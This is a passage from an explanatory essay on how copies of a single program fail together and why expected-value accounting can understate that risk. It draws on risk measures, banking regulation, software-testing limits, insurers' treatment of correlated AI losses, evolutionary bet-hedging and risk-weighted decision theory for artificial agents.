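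In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. One of them, *subadditivity*, requires that the risk of two holdings together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk violates this requirement here, because each centre alone has a value at risk of zero but 1,000 independent centres together have a value at risk of 18 stoppages. Acerbi and Tasche point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that managers who rely on value at risk may therefore see no reason to diversify. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because it is always subadditive.

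Expected shortfall also shows no benefit from diversification when losses are perfectly correlated. A single centre has an expected shortfall of $200,000, since the worst 1 percent of its years are the ones in which it stops. For 1,000 centres, the figure falls to about $3,900 per centre if their programs are independent, but stays at $200,000 if they share one all-or-nothing program.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a more general result for a group of AI agents that share one model. Each agent has losses of its own, with an average of *μ*, and a shared shock with probability *q* costs every agent an amount *M*. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss at level *τ* approaches

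$$\frac{Mq}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

as long as *q* is no greater than 1 − *τ*. The agents' own losses shrink to their average, but the shock counts in full however many agents there are. With the postal figures, *M* is $200,000, *q* is 0.01, *τ* is 0.99 and *μ* is zero, which again gives $200,000.

Pooling agents still reduces the reserve each one needs when their losses are less than perfectly correlated. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Nagaraj and Lee calculate the reserve per agent at the 99 percent level. One agent alone needs $2,245, each agent in a group of 256 independent agents needs $153, and each agent in a group of 256 that share a model needs $782. Pooling therefore cuts the reserve per agent by about two-thirds even when the agents share a model, although Nagaraj and Lee describe that group as earning essentially no credit for diversification.

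Expected shortfall also depends on the chosen level. At 99 percent, the service with a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything has an expected shortfall of about 116 centres, less than the 144 for the service with ten programs. At 99.9 percent, its expected shortfall is all 1,000 centres, compared with about 212 for the service with ten programs.

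## Does expected-value accounting leave out the risk that everything fails at once?

A postal service that adds up the expected results of its 1,000 centres gets the same total whether they run one program or a thousand, even though a single program can stop every centre on the same morning. This suggests an argument against judging shared programs by their expected value:

1. Amortized accounting values a design by adding up the expected net values of its separate deployments.
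2. Correlation between failures does not change that sum.
3. A given number of failures does more harm when they happen together than when they happen at different times.
4. Amortized accounting therefore leaves out a real cost of copying.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 3 holds only for some kinds of deployment. The argument is also an objection to one way of doing the accounting, not to expected value itself.

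### Adding up the deployments one by one

People who spread the cost of a design across deployments usually do leave out the risk that everything fails at once, because the amortized value of one deployment, *B − L − D/n*, has no term for what happens at the others. Expected-value theory does not require this omission, since Russell and Subramanian's general definition assigns values to whole histories.

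Bankers also neglected system-wide risk before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Haldane and May's *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* describes increasingly elaborate financial instruments that were meant to optimize returns to individual institutions, with "essentially no attention" given to their effects on the system as a whole. Supervisors have since moved from judging single firms towards judging the whole system. *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* discusses this shift and the "fallacy of composition" behind the older approach, the assumption that a financial system is stable if each firm in it is stable.

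The premise about correlation is a theorem, but it takes the expected loss at each centre as given. A manager would normally estimate that loss from ordinary breakdowns, in which one centre stops while the rest keep working. If a stoppage causes a larger loss when other centres have stopped too, her estimate is too low for a network that tends to stop all at once. She could avoid the error by averaging each centre's losses over a period that includes several total stoppages, but with one total stoppage a century, no postal service has records that go back far enough.

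### When failures do more harm together

A loss is *convex* if each additional simultaneous failure adds more to it than the one before. Suppose the loss from a stoppage equals the square of the number of centres that stop. Ten centres stopping together every year and a thousand stopping together once a century both average ten stopped centres a year. The yearly stoppages lose 100 units a year, while the rare one loses a million units at once, an average of 10,000 a year.

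Convexity, where harm grows faster than the number of failures, usually comes from something the deployments share. Repair crews, spare machines and neighbouring centres can easily help a few centres that have stopped, but there are not enough of them when many stop together.

Failing together is worse when deployments can stand in for one another, but better when they form a chain. Suppose two centres each have a 1 percent chance of stopping, and sharing a program makes them stop together rather than independently. If either can sort all the town's mail alone, the mail stops only when both do, and sharing a program raises the chance of that from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. If every letter has to pass through both centres, the mail stops when either one does, and sharing a program lowers the chance from 1.99 percent to 1 percent.

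A shared flaw can also be easier to diagnose, since one investigation and one correction serve every copy, while ten separate flaws need ten investigations. Harm can also level off. Once 800 of the 1,000 centres have stopped, very few letters get through, so losing the other 200 changes little. The additive accounts may still be badly wrong, because a program that stops every centre or none can do more than 1,000 times as much harm as a single stoppage, even if the last few hundred centres add almost nothing.

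### Repair crews for fifty centres

The postal example so far has assumed that a stopped centre costs $200,000 however many others have stopped. Suppose instead that the repair crews can handle 50 centres at that price, and that every further stopped centre costs $2 million because it stays shut for weeks. In millions of dollars, the cost of *N* stopped centres is

$$C(N) = \begin{cases} 0.2N & \text{if } N \le 50 \\ 10 + 2(N-50) & \text{if } N > 50 \end{cases}$$

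A total stoppage costs $10 million for the first 50 centres and $1.9 billion for the other 950. If all the centres run the same program, the chance of a total stoppage is 1 percent a year, so the expected loss is $19.1 million a year. The additive accounts give a figure of $2 million.

Now suppose the service runs ten independent programs in 100 centres each. If *j* of them fail, the loss is 200*j* − 90 million dollars. The 90 is what the crews save by repairing 50 centres at the low price instead of the high one. On average 0.1 programs fail in a year, and the chance that at least one fails is 9.56 percent, so the expected loss is

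$$200 \times 0.1 - 90 \times 0.0956 \approx 11.4$$

million dollars a year. (This treats programs that fail in the same year as failing together. If their failures never overlapped, the figure would be $11.0 million.)

| | 1 program | 10 programs | 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year, additive accounts | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss a year, with limited repair crews | $19.1 million | $11.4 million | $2 million |
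| Cost of the designs | $10 million | $100 million | $10 billion |

With one program, the service benefits from its cheap repairs about once a century, and 950 centres go without. With ten programs, it benefits about once a decade. With a thousand, almost every stoppage can be repaired cheaply, and the additive accounts are right.

Even so, a single program may cost less overall. Ten programs save $7.7 million a year but cost an extra $90 million to design, so they take nearly 12 years to pay for themselves, or longer if the service has to borrow the money. If the service replaces its software every ten years, one program costs $201 million in design and expected losses over that period, and ten programs cost $214 million. Adding only a second program shortens the payback time only slightly, to about 11 years, because it saves about $0.9 million a year and costs $10 million to design.

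The additive accounts would still have understated the value of testing, so a manager who relied on them might choose the right number of programs but spend far too little on checking the one she chose. In the earlier additive estimate, $5 million of testing halved the chance of a total stoppage and took five years to pay for itself in a network of 1,000 centres. With limited repair crews, the same testing saves about $9.6 million a year and pays for itself in just over six months.

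The number of programs also affects how much extra repair crews are worth. Enough crews to repair one more centre at the low price save $1.8 million whenever the service needs them, which is little compared with the loss when a single program stops a thousand centres. The saving averages about $18,000 a year with one program and about $172,000 a year with ten.

### Counting all the deployments together

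The $19.1 million is itself an expected value. It comes from working out the cost of each possible number of stopped centres and then averaging, instead of averaging at each centre and then adding. For the whole network, the value over one period is

$$V = nB - E[C(N)] - D$$

If every stopped centre causes the same loss regardless of the others, $E[C(N)]$ equals *nL* and this formula agrees with the amortized one. Otherwise, only this formula includes the harm of simultaneous failure. The amortized accounts are mistaken because they add up the deployments separately, and a designer can keep expected value as the standard by defining utility over all the deployments together.

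This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it must accept that the usual method understates the expected loss in the example almost tenfold. They must also accept that a single deployment has no value of its own that an accountant can look up, because the value depends on what the other deployments run. When one more centre joins a large network with a single program, it adds $20,000 a year to the expected loss (1 percent of $2 million), but a manager who pays only the $200,000 repair bill will count $2,000.

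The reply also requires more information. The amortized formula requires only the average loss at one centre, which a vendor can estimate from its service records. The formula for the whole network requires the probability of every possible number of simultaneous failures and the cost of each. Someone may want to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, but that is risk aversion, and the example does not depend on it.

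### What is safest for each bank

A postal service at least owns all its centres. Most copies of a popular program belong to separate organizations, and none of them has a reason to keep accounts for the whole group. Nicholas Beale, David Rand and colleagues studied this conflict among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2011. In their model, several banks divide their money among several assets that may lose value, and a bank fails if its losses exceed a certain threshold. When *k* banks fail together, the cost to society is

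$$c(k) = k^s, \qquad s \ge 1$$

With *s* = 1, ten failures cost ten times as much as one, and with *s* = 2 they cost a hundred times as much. A regulator wants to minimize this expected cost, while each bank wants to minimize its own chance of failing.

A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money across many assets. But if all the banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same assets and fail in the same circumstances. When *s* is 1, the regulator wants what the banks want, because only the average number of failures matters. As *s* rises, society benefits more from banks holding different assets from one another, even though this makes some of them more likely to fail. Beale and colleagues found that the banks' exposure to risk and the differences between their holdings largely explained the expected cost in their model systems. They suggested that regulators could reward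 banks for diversifying differently from one another.

In a hypothetical example of this conflict, two banks can invest in two assets. Each year, each asset independently has a 10 percent chance of a moderate fall, which ruins a bank that holds only that asset, and a 1 percent chance of a severe fall, which ruins even a bank with half its money there. A bank that holds one asset has an 11 percent chance of failing. A bank that splits its money equally has about a 3 percent chance, because it fails only after a severe fall in either asset or moderate falls in both. Both banks will therefore want to split their money. But if both do, they always fail together, and the chance of a double failure is about 3 percent, compared with 1.2 percent if each held a different asset.

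In this example, separate holdings are better for society only if the loss is very convex. A double failure would have to be more than 11 times as bad as a single one, which means an *s* of about 3.5. In the postal example, a total stoppage is 9,550 times as bad as a single one, which corresponds to an *s* of about 1.3. The function *k^s* is a modelling assumption, so the model can show which way the regulator should lean, but someone still has to find out how convex the real losses are.

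The most thoroughly tested program on the market may be the safest choice for each customer considered alone, but if they all buy it, they are all exposed to the same failures. A customer who buys a different, slightly worse program bears the whole disadvantage of using it, while others get most of the benefit.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

Irreversible loss is the extreme case of convexity. Suppose a centre that stops can reopen only if other centres lend it staff and machines. If the centres run separate programs, about ten stop each year, the others reopen them, and the network can continue indefinitely at close to its full size. If they share one program that stops either every centre or none, the first stoppage leaves no centre able to help the others reopen. In any year that begins with the network running, the expected number of stoppages is the same in both cases, but a shared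 stoppage also ends service in every later year.

Expected value can include those later years. Suppose the network provides $50 million of benefits a year, and the service discounts future benefits by 3 percent a year. If nothing else threatened the network, its future benefits would be worth about $1.7 billion, and a 1 percent annual risk of losing it would have an expected cost of about $17 million a year. At a 1 percent discount rate, those benefits would be worth $5 billion, and the same risk would have an expected cost of $50 million a year. A decision about irreversible loss can therefore depend as much on the discount rate as on the quality of the program.

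The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born can reject this conclusion. But they and Parfit disagree about what to count as a loss, and both could still calculate an expected value.

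Treating such a loss as infinite makes expected values useless for comparing options that risk it. Every option with any chance of the loss would have the same infinitely bad expectation, so a 1 percent chance would look no worse than one in a billion. The designer has to assign the loss a finite value or set a separate limit on the probability she will accept.

### A probability that testing cannot establish

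All these calculations need the probability that the shared program fails everywhere. When that probability is very low, testing cannot establish it, as Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a standard of the kind that engineers set for aircraft controls. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. The expected time until testers see a single failure depends on how many units they run at once:

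| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also very weak evidence. To be reasonably sure of telling this system from one that fails ten times as often, the testers need to see about three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 units.

Testing a program to a very low failure rate can still take decades when testers fix bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over six versions. If that trend continued, the program would meet a target of one failure in a billion hours after about 17 fixes. Finding the last of those 17 bugs would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in service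 and the testers ran it a thousand times faster.

A shared trigger makes the problem worse. Running 10,000 units shortens the test when each unit counts as a separate trial. But if the flaw appears only on a certain date, or only after postcodes change format, the 10,000 units amount to one trial unless the testers think of that trigger and try it.

The postal service would learn very little from ten years without a total stoppage. At the usual 95 percent confidence, that record is compatible with an annual chance of stoppage as high as 26 percent. Lowering that upper limit to 1 percent would take about 300 years without a stoppage. Yet the choice between one program and ten depends heavily on this chance. Ten programs take over a century to pay for themselves if the chance is 0.1 percent a year, but less than three years if it is 5 percent. For software that lasts ten years, ten programs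 become cheaper than one at about 1.2 percent. The example assumed 1 percent, and no feasible test could distinguish that from 1.2 percent.

Using separate versions makes the risk of system failure hard to measure, because that risk depends on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a system that runs three versions once a second and takes a vote, so it fails only if at least two are wrong on the same run. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, the chance that the system fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 percent.

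Testing can show that versions fail together too often to be independent, but when failures are very rare, it cannot show that they are independent. Suppose each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a double failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the chance of a system failure by a factor of more than 300. The $11.4 million for ten programs in the postal example is therefore a best case, because it holds only if the programs fail independently.

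These limits apply to testing. A mathematical proof that code meets its specification doesn't require waiting for rare failures, but it doesn't show that the specification covers the right conditions. The specification for Ariane 5's guidance units left out the rocket's own trajectory. In most cases the probability of a total failure will be partly a guess. A designer can still calculate how high that probability would have to be to change her decision, and then ask whether she can rule out a value that high.

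### What insurers charge for correlated losses

Correlation raises the price of insurance even when losses are not convex. Suppose an insurer covers all 1,000 sorting centres and each stopped centre costs $200,000. Expected claims are $2 million a year whether the centres run independent programs or a single one, but the insurer also needs enough money to pay in a bad year. If it holds the expected shortfall at the 99 percent level, it needs about $3.9 million for independent programs and $200 million for a single one. If investors want an extra 8 percent a year for tying up the money beyond the first $2 million, the insurer has to charge about $2.15 million for the independent programs and nearly $18 million for the single one. A real insurer would charge less for the single program, because the same reserve could also back its policies on storms and car accidents, which seldom produce their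 worst claims in the same year.

In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on such losses from AI. Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the report distinguishes *concentration*, where many organizations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from *correlation*, where apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. The report sorts AI risks by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. At the other extreme are systemic losses whose causes and scale nobody can predict, and the largest of these may need schemes shared with governments, like those for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

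The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost, so it is better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how large the danger is. In a report covered by Asia Insurance Review, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance company Armilla argue that loss histories and the other usual tools for managing a portfolio become unreliable for systemic AI risk.

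Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to do so. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. By the executive's account, the obstacle to insuring AI is that losses could be correlated.

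Other evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that a growing number of US insurers have applied to use in liability policies. Together they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would adopt them. The exclusions apply to a single chatbot's libel as much as to a thousand simultaneous failures, so insurers may be responding as much to unclear liability and a lack of data as to correlation.

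Not all insurers have withdrawn. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, rather than adding exclusions. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. An insurer with such a policy may already be exposed to correlated AI losses that it has not charged for.

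## Risk that strikes all copies and risk that strikes each separately

An insurer that covers 1,000 centres that all run the same program faces *aggregate risk*, which is risk that strikes them all together. Risk that strikes each centre separately is *idiosyncratic*. Evolutionary biologists have long studied this difference, because a genotype (the set of genes an organism inherits) is much like a program copied into many bodies. When all the bodies depend on the same weather, the genotype with the most offspring on average may still die out.

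### Seeds that share the weather

Suppose a plant lives for one year, and each of its seeds can germinate in spring or stay dormant until the next spring. A seed that germinates leaves four new seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one. A dormant seed is still one seed a year later. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and the seeds cannot sense which is coming.

If a fraction *f* of the seeds germinate, a wet year multiplies the number of seeds by 4*f* + (1 − *f*), or 1 + 3*f*, and a dry year multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The average of these factors is 1 + *f*, which is highest, at 2, when every seed germinates. But then the first dry year kills the whole population. After ten years the expected number of seeds is 1,024 for each original seed, but there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that any seeds are left, in which case there are about a million for each original seed.

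Over a long period about half the years are wet. The yearly factors multiply, so the typical growth factor per year is their *geometric mean*, the square root of their product:

$$g(f) = \sqrt{(1+3f)(1-f)}$$

The population's long-run growth rate is highest when a third of the seeds germinate. The population then doubles in a wet year and loses a third of its seeds in a dry one, which gives a long-run growth factor of about 1.155 a year. If more than two-thirds germinate, the population eventually shrinks, even though its average growth factor is above 1.67. Biologists call it *bet-hedging* when organisms give up some average success for less variation from year to year.

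If each seed had its own weather instead, a single seed's chances would be the same, but half of the germinating seeds would get rain every year. A large population in which every seed germinated would double each year, and no other strategy would do as well.

Real weather is somewhere in between. Suppose a share *h* of the sites are wet in a good year and a share 1 − *h* are wet in a bad year. The correlation between two sites is then *r* = (2*h* − 1)², and if every seed germinates, the long-run growth factor is 2√(1 − *r*).

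| Correlation between sites | Growth factor if all germinate | Best fraction to germinate | Growth factor at that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | all | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.73 | all | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | all | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.155 |

In this example, hedging does not increase the growth factor until the correlation exceeds 0.5. A correlation of 0.1 made 1,000 sorting centres vary as much as ten independent ones, but here it would only reduce the growth factor from 2 to 1.90 and would not change the best strategy.

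### One genotype that behaves in two ways

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, derived the best fraction of seeds to germinate for any set of possible yields and their probabilities. The model allows for dormant seeds that die in the soil. If a tenth of them died each year in the example above, the best fraction to germinate would rise from 33 to about 35 percent, and the growth factor would fall from 1.155 to about 1.08. A genotype that never germinated would die out as its seeds decayed (Rees, 1994).

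Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, give a rule for when to mix a safe choice with a risky one. If the safe yield is above the ordinary mean of the risky yields, every individual should take the safe choice. If it is below their *harmonic mean*, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal and gives much more weight to low yields, every individual should take the risky choice. Between the two means, the population grows fastest when some individuals do each. Germinating has an ordinary mean of 2 and a harmonic mean of 0, and dormancy, with a yield of 1, falls between them. Mixing is best here only if a dry year is close to a total failure for germinating seeds. If a germinating seed left an average of 0.6 seeds in a dry year instead of none, the harmonic mean would be about 1.04, and every seed should germinate.

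Seeds cannot coordinate which third of them will germinate, but each can germinate with a probability of one third. In a large population, the law of large numbers then keeps the fraction that germinates close to one third. Cooper and Kaplan named this "adaptive coin-flipping" in 1982. *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) compares it with the way investors spread their money, which involves similar mathematics.

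Each seed has to randomize independently. If a single random draw each year decided for all of them, there would be a 1 in 6 chance every year that they all germinated and the year was dry. The average growth factor would still be 1.33, but the population would certainly die out eventually. A genotype that randomizes recreates the mixture of germinating and dormant seeds every year, whereas a mixture of two genotypes, one that always germinates and one that never does, would lose the one that germinates in the first dry year.

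Software designers can diversify the copies of one program without creating a second design by having each copy make random choices independently. This helps only if at least one of the possible choices is safe when the triggering event occurs. Randomizing does not protect against a flaw in code that every copy runs whatever it chooses.

Brennan and Lo's general model covers individuals who live for one period and choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. Their offspring inherit the same probability *f* of choosing *a*. If everyone who takes the same action has the same number of offspring, $x_a$ or $x_b$, the long-run growth of the population depends on

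$$\mu(f) = E\big[\log\big(f x_a + (1-f) x_b\big)\big]$$

The logarithm turns a product of growth factors into a sum, so maximizing this average is the same as maximizing the geometric mean.

In one example, individuals choose between *a* and *b*, and everyone in a generation faces the same conditions. In 60 percent of generations, those who choose *a* have three offspring and those who choose *b* have none, and in the rest the results are reversed. Always choosing *a* gives each individual the best chance of reproducing, but if everyone does so, the population dies out the first time conditions favour *b*. The population grows fastest, by a factor of about 1.53 per generation, if each individual chooses *a* with a probability of 60 percent. If conditions varied separately for each individual, always choosing *a* would be best and the factor would be 1.8. After 50 generations, that population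 would be about 3,325 times as large as the one with shared conditions.

In experiments, people, fish and pigeons have matched their choices to probabilities in this way, even when they would have done better by always choosing the more likely option. Brennan and Lo suggest that shared risks in the evolutionary past explain the habit. They acknowledge that other experiments have found departures from it. Their model allows for some of these, because exact matching is best only for certain numbers of offspring.

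According to Brennan and Lo, Cooper and Kaplan thought of coin-flipping as a kind of altruism, since some individuals seem to sacrifice their own prospects for the population. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, stresses that the geometric-mean principle describes a population, not an individual. The seeds do not have to sacrifice anything, at least if success means a large share of the next generation. When a third of the seeds germinate, a germinating seed contributes four seeds to a doubled population in a wet year, twice the average share, and nothing in a dry year. A dormant seed contributes half the average share in a wet year and one and a half times the average share in a dry one. Averaged over one wet and one dry year, both choices give exactly the average share.

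### How much more a shared risk counts

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asked what attitude to risk natural selection would produce. In a fixed environment, selection favours the type with the most expected offspring, which leads to expected utility theory. In a random environment, it favours a type that is less averse to idiosyncratic risk than to risk that is correlated across individuals. That type may even choose a gamble that looks worse to an individual in every respect.

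For example, suppose each individual in one gamble tosses a separate coin and has either four offspring or none. In a second gamble, a single toss gives everyone an average of either 4.2 offspring or 0.1. An individual would prefer the shared toss, since both its good and its bad outcome are slightly better. But over the long run, a population that took the separate gambles would double every generation, while one that took the shared gamble would shrink by about a third per generation.

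McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, calculated how much more a shared risk counts. If a catastrophe kills a proportion *p* of the individuals that carry a particular gene variant, each death reduces the variant's long-run growth as much as $\alpha$ independent deaths would, where

$$\alpha = -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{p}$$

When a catastrophe kills 10 percent of the carriers, $\alpha$ is only 1.05. It is about 1.5 at 60 percent and 4.7 at 99 percent, and it is infinite if the catastrophe kills them all. This is a special case of convex loss. Killing the second half of the population is worse than killing the first, because it leaves nobody to reproduce.

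In another of their examples, travellers can all take the same plane or drive separately, with each car's risk of crashing independent of the others. If the plane is ten times as safe as a car, growth is fastest when 90 percent of the travellers fly and 10 percent drive, although slightly more people then die on the roads than in the air. The plane is like a thoroughly tested program that everyone could use, and the cars are like less reliable programs that fail separately. McNamara and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection may explain why people dread disasters that kill many at once. That is speculative, since it requires that one event could have struck most carriers of a gene among early humans.

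### Shared risks that do no extra harm

Correlation does not always slow a population's growth. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) let births and deaths occur continuously instead of once a year. They distinguish environmental variations, which change the rates of birth and death, from natural disasters, which reduce the population immediately.

*Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) explains why environmental variation shared by a whole population can be harmless. If the population grows at 4 percent a year in good times and 2 percent in bad times, and the two are equally common, its long-run growth rate is 3 percent. The rate would be the same if good and bad times came to each individual separately. This equivalence holds only if birth and death rates do not depend on age. When they do, *Evolved attitudes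 to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) found that shared variation in fertility can raise growth if it affects the young and reduce it if it affects the old.

The damage in the seed example comes from losing a large part of the population at once. A flaw that slightly slowed every sorting centre in some months would more closely resemble environmental variation, while one that stopped every centre would more closely resemble a natural disaster.

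Heller and Robson also found a kind of correlation that speeds up growth. Suppose each individual has a 10 percent chance of a birth rate of 5 percent a year and otherwise has no offspring, so the expected rate is 0.5 percent. If offspring inherit their parent's rate, and each individual draws a new one about once a century, their formula gives a long-run growth rate of about 4.1 percent, because families with the high rate multiply until they make up most of the population. Heller and Robson call this correlation between parent and offspring *vertical*, and correlation among individuals of the same generation *horizontal*. Repeatedly copying whichever program has worked best produces both kinds. It spreads a good design quickly but leaves all the copies with the same failure set.

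### Designers who do not want the fastest growth

Natural selection favours genotypes that grow fast in the long run, but a designer may want something else. As Brennan and Lo note, the economist Paul Samuelson argued that maximizing the geometric mean of an investment is right only for people with logarithmic utility, who value every doubling of their wealth equally and consider losing everything infinitely bad.

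A farmer who will sell all her seeds next autumn at a fixed price and cares only about her expected income should let every seed germinate. A company with fields in 1,000 separate climates should do the same if it can restock failed fields from successful ones. For the company, the weather in each field is an idiosyncratic risk, even though all the seeds in that field share it.

A sorting centre that stops for a week and reopens can handle as much mail the next year as before, so the postal service's losses from different years add up instead of multiplying. They would multiply, as in the seed example, if stopped centres never reopened or if the service had to pay for each year's operations out of the previous year's surplus. In most other cases, a designer who used the geometric mean would be too cautious.

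### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

People who care about totals often defend expected value by arguing that good and bad luck even out over many decisions, so someone who always chooses the highest expected value will almost certainly end up with the highest total. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, examined a colleague's version of this argument. Samuelson had offered him a coin-toss bet that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

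Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach must also refuse the series of 100. However much money the colleague had before the hundredth toss, he would rather not make the last bet, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The condition about wealth is very demanding. Economists often use an exponential utility function to represent a person whose attitude to a bet is the same at every level of wealth. If such a person is just cautious enough to refuse Samuelson's bet, he must also refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning $1 billion. Samuelson warned that the theorem does not cover people who would accept the single bet if they were richer. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent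 with expected utility, so the colleague may have been rational.

Samuelson made two other points that matter more for copied programs. He rejected the rule of choosing whatever will most probably leave a person better off, since it would have anyone accept a bet with a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 percent chance of losing a million. He also distinguished adding risks from subdividing them. An insurer that covers twice as many ships can lose twice as much. Its owners become safer when they divide the same ships among more people, so that each has a small stake in many voyages. To subdivide his risk in the same way, the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets that each risked $1 to win $2.

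Samuelson and his colleague both assumed a separate toss for each bet. If one toss decided all hundred bets, the colleague would have an even chance of losing $10,000, and he could not count on wins to offset losses. When a flaw would stop every copy of a program, a vendor who sells another hundred copies raises the stakes on a single toss. Dividing the same deployments among programs that fail independently would subdivide the risk in Samuelson's sense.

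### Expected utility without a long run

Another defence of expected utility does not depend on a decision being repeated. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will choose as if maximizing expected utility. One of the most disputed axioms is Savage's *sure-thing principle*: if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that result should not affect which option a person prefers. The axioms apply to single decisions, so this defence is just as strong when all the copies fail together.

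However, the defence does not show that a designer should ignore risk. Thoma explains in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) that many economists treat utility as whatever number represents a person's preferences. On that reading, someone who thinks all lives are equally valuable may still prefer saving 100 people for certain to an even chance of saving 300. Designers of artificial agents, by contrast, usually take utility to measure how well the agent achieves its goals. If the goal is to save lives and every life counts equally, maximizing expected utility requires taking the gamble.

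The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the sure-thing principle in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *R* of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes, and a probability *p* of the better one, its *risk-weighted expected utility* is

$$\text{REU} = u_{\text{worst}} + R(p)\,(u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}})$$

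If *R*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *R*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value.

Thoma gives the example of an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Choosing the second saves either two more people or one fewer, so this is Samuelson's bet with lives instead of hundreds of dollars. The expected number saved is higher at the second, at 1.5 people. But with *R*(*p*) = *p*² and equal value for every life, going to the second accident is worth only 0.75 lives, so the centre should choose the first.

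Suppose a hundred centres face this choice and all use the same rule. If the missions succeed or fail independently, always choosing the second accident has a risk-weighted value of about 142 lives, more than the 100 that the safe choice would save. If one shared cause makes them all succeed or all fail, there is an even chance of saving 300 people or none, and the risk-weighted value is only 75, so the safe choice is better. The attitude to risk and the expected number saved, 150, are the same in both cases, so the correlation accounts for the different choice.

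This bears on a dispute about whether Buchak's theory differs from expected utility theory in practice. *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) argues that the theory makes little difference for people who judge whole courses of action instead of single choices. *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (Wilkinson 2021) replies that such arguments do not refute theories that allow for risk aversion. *Is risk aversion irrational?* (Stefánsson 2018) similarly finds that the best axiomatic case against refusing a bet like Samuelson's depends on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion should doubt. However this dispute about long series of separate gambles is settled, Buchak's theory and expected utility theory can still differ sharply on a single gamble that every copy wins or loses together.

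### Whose attitude to risk should an artificial agent have?

Thoma calls an artificial agent a *moral proxy* because it makes decisions on behalf of people, and her *moral proxy problem* is to decide which people. A self-driving car could choose as its owner would in that situation, or as a designer or regulator would when setting the behaviour of thousands of cars at once. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) notes that these points of view differ when cars affect one another, since a designer can look for the driving style that is safest for everybody. Thoma argues that they can differ even when the cars don't affect one another.

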